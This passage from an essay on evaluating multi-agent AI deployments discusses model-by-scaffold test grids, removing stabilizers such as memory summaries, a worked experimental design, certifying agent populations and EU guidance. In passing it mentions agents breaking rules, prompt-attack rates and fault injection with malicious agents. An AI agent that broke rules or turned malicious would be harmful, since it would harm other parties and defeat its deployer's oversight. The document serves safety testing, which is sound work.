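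Only someone who can switch off parts of the full system, normally the deployer, can run these tests. A regulator could require them and check the records. The tests support a safety claim about the failures the deployer tried, for as long as each lasted in the test.

### "A market of different agents will be safe"

Here evaluators need to measure the market, using many separate populations with a realistic mixture of agents. Tests of individual products can't establish the claim, even if every product passes. If ten companies each test their agent only with copies of itself, they leave all 45 pairs of different products untested, along with all 120 groups of three. The untested combinations might behave better or worse than the tested ones. In *Emergence World*, Grok agents broke the rules much less often in the mixed town than among themselves.

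No single company can make this claim. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers by who governs them. In the first, one organisation controls every agent and can test the whole system. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, as in an online marketplace, so the operator could require entrants to join shared tests. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. A regulator could commission tests for that tier, but could vouch only for mixtures of agents like those it had tested.

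### Tests that connect the claims

Four kinds of comparison show how far a result at one level bears on another.

**Crossing models with scaffolds.** Evaluators run every model in every scaffold on the same tasks. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, use such a grid to calculate an interaction residual, which is how far one pairing departs from what the averages predict:

Δ = v(m, h) − v(m) − v(h) + v

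Here v(m, h) is the result for model m in harness h, v(m) is the model's average over all harnesses, v(h) is the harness's average over all models, and v is the overall average. In the attack rates above, GLM-5.2 averages 30.4 per cent, OpenClaw averages 55.2 and the whole table averages 43.5, so the predicted rate for GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw is 30.4 + 55.2 − 43.5 = 42.1 per cent. The actual rate was 54.7, which leaves a residual of about 13 points. If all the residuals in a cooperation study were near zero, a developer could reasonably predict the result for an untested pairing from the averages, but if they were large, somebody would have to test it.

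Zhang and colleagues also record whether each run ended normally and produced output the evaluator could score, correct or not. In 52,168 runs, the pairings that solved the most tasks were not always the ones that finished properly most often. Cooperation studies need to record this too, because an agent whose software crashes before it sends a payment hasn't chosen to withhold it.

**Removing one stabilizer at a time** shows what each part contributes while the others are working, but it can miss parts that back each other up. If a memory summary and a reminder both mention the agent's promises, removing either may change nothing, and a deployer could conclude that neither matters. Removing both might end cooperation, so the experiment also needs a condition without either one.

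Replacing a reminder with neutral text of equal length keeps the interruption and the prompt length the same, as the placebos in *ContextEcho* do, so any remaining difference comes from what the reminder says.

A scripted partner follows the same rule in every condition, which isolates the effect on the agent. Copies of the agent and agents built on other models are more realistic partners, but they respond to the agent, so a small change in its behavior can grow over a long game. Using both kinds of partner shows how much of a difference comes from the agent itself.

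### A worked design

Suppose a company sells an agent that arranges deliveries with other companies' agents, and could run it on any of three models. The agent sees the last ten rounds, a summary of everything earlier and a reminder of its promises. The company tests five versions of the scaffold:

1. the full scaffold
2. the scaffold without the summary
3. the scaffold without the reminder
4. the scaffold with neutral text in place of the reminder
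5. the scaffold with neither the summary nor the reminder

Each version plays a repeated social dilemma against four partners: a script that always cooperates, a script that copies the agent's previous move, an agent that runs on a fourth model with a fixed scaffold, and a copy of the agent itself. That makes 3 × 5 × 4 = 60 conditions. The company runs 40 games of 200 rounds in each condition, for a total of 2,400 games, or 480,000 rounds.

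Comparing versions 1 and 4 gives the effect of the reminder's content, and comparing 4 and 3 gives the effect of having any text in that position. Versions 1, 2, 3 and 5 together show whether the summary and the reminder reinforce each other. The full scaffold's results against the fourth model's agent come closest to supporting a claim about the product, provided that agent resembles the real partners. The spread across all five versions gives some evidence about each model's tendency, though five variants of one company's scaffold are a narrow set.

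To test for failures, the company makes two copies of each game with the full scaffold at round 100. The summary stops working in one copy and the reminder stops working in the other, while the original continues as the control. There are 3 × 4 × 40 = 480 games with the full scaffold, so this adds 960 half-length games, or 96,000 rounds.

If cooperation rates vary between games with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average of 40 games has a standard error of about 4 points. Averaged over the four partners, the effect of removing the reminder from one model has a standard error of about 2.8 points. The difference in that effect between two models, which is the interaction effect, has a standard error of about 4 points. The company would therefore have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an interaction effect of 11 points, and would easily detect one as large as the 60 points in the invented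 example of models A and B. With only one type of partner, the interaction effect would have to be about 22 points to have the same chance of being detected.

More rounds per game would barely reduce the uncertainty, which comes mainly from differences between games. The design also can't support a claim about a market, since no game has more than two players.

### Certifying a population

*Emergence World* recommends testing models in representative mixtures and extends the argument to safety certification. Evaluators can also use its simulated world to apply fault injection to a whole society of agents, staging shocks such as an agent that turns malicious, a phishing attack or a sudden shortage. They would then watch whether the damage spreads, how the other agents detect it and whether the population recovers.

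The number of populations tested limits how low a risk of collapse evaluators could certify. If they run 60 independent populations and none collapses, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of collapse is below about 5 per cent. To get below 1 per cent, they need about 300 populations without a collapse. Adding more agents to each population doesn't reduce the number of populations needed, because agents in the same population affect one another.

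Shorter runs might make this affordable. *Emergence World* reports that its five towns had visibly diverged within the first week of their 15-day runs, and suggests that early signs could predict later outcomes. Five towns are far too few to establish that. Before relying on warning signs, a certifier would need to identify them in one set of full-length runs and check that they predict outcomes in another.

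A representative population is also hard to define. The mixture of models changes whenever a popular product switches models, so a certificate for last spring's market may not apply to this one. A certifier could test a range of mixtures, including one in which a single model dominates, and state the range on the certificate, which would lapse when the market moved outside that range. But someone would have to track which models the market's agents run on, and nobody has that information for the open internet.

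### What official guidance asks evaluators to test

The safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to providers of models with systemic risk and not to AI systems, but it includes a principle of assessing risks in context. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the relevant appendix in *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), evaluations must match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the model's expected use, for example by adapting the scaffolding, the tools and the amount of computation.

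The code doesn't let providers rely on a bare prompt when they expect people to use a model as an agent. This requirement is meant for elicitation, or drawing out the most a model can do. But to measure cooperation, evaluators need to find the conditions under which a model behaves worst, and the scaffold that gets the best work out of a model may not reveal them.

Tech Policy Press' *A wakeup call for governance of multiagent AI interactions* praises the Code of Practice as the first governance framework to acknowledge the risks of interactions between agents. Acknowledging those risks falls well short of testing a market of interacting agents. A provider can build a realistic scaffold for its own model without knowing which other agents the model will meet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers can also comply with the underlying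 law without following the code, and enforcement starts on 2 August 2026.

The Australian report comes closer to supporting the third and fourth claims. Reid and colleagues describe an "agent-system evaluation gap", in which agents that each pass their own tests still fail together. They propose assembling the agents and infrastructure as the organisation will deploy them, then letting the agents interact over many rounds in a controlled environment. They suggest starting with few agents and a limited set of actions, and adding complexity as trust in the controls grows. They also warn that a language model used as a judge may share the errors of the agents it evaluates, which is a good reason to score cooperation from recorded moves where possible.

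The report offers these as options for organisations to choose from. It prescribes no specific controls, makes no policy recommendations, and sets no number of runs or pass mark. Its instructions for system tests also don't include separating the model's contribution from the scaffold's. An organisation could therefore follow the report's advice and find that its system works, but still not know whether it would work with a newer model.

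### The objection of cost

This testing is expensive, and adding a fourth model to the worked design adds 20 conditions and 800 games. Developers release new models every few months, so a slow study may describe a product that no longer exists. Small deployers might skip testing if they can't afford the only acceptable test.

Large grids are feasible when each run is short. Gringras collected more than 60,000 scored answers, and Zhang and colleagues ran 111 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. It is harder to run hundreds of simulated markets for weeks each, and the objection is strongest there.

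For the other claims, a company can test in stages. It might start with ten games in each of the 60 conditions, 600 in total, then run more where the differences look large or the consequences would be serious. The second-stage estimates should come from new games, because the largest differences in the first stage will be partly luck. Some runs also need many rounds, since *Coopshift* found differences between models in one-shot games that disappeared or reversed over 200 rounds.

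Developers could save deployers some work by publishing results for a few widely used scaffolds, with the prompts and settings. A deployer could then test its own scaffold on one or two models and check whether the published pattern holds. If it doesn't, the deployer needs a larger study or a narrower claim. A company that has tested its agent only with the memory working can still report how the agent behaved, as long as it tells customers that it hasn't tested what happens when the memory fails.
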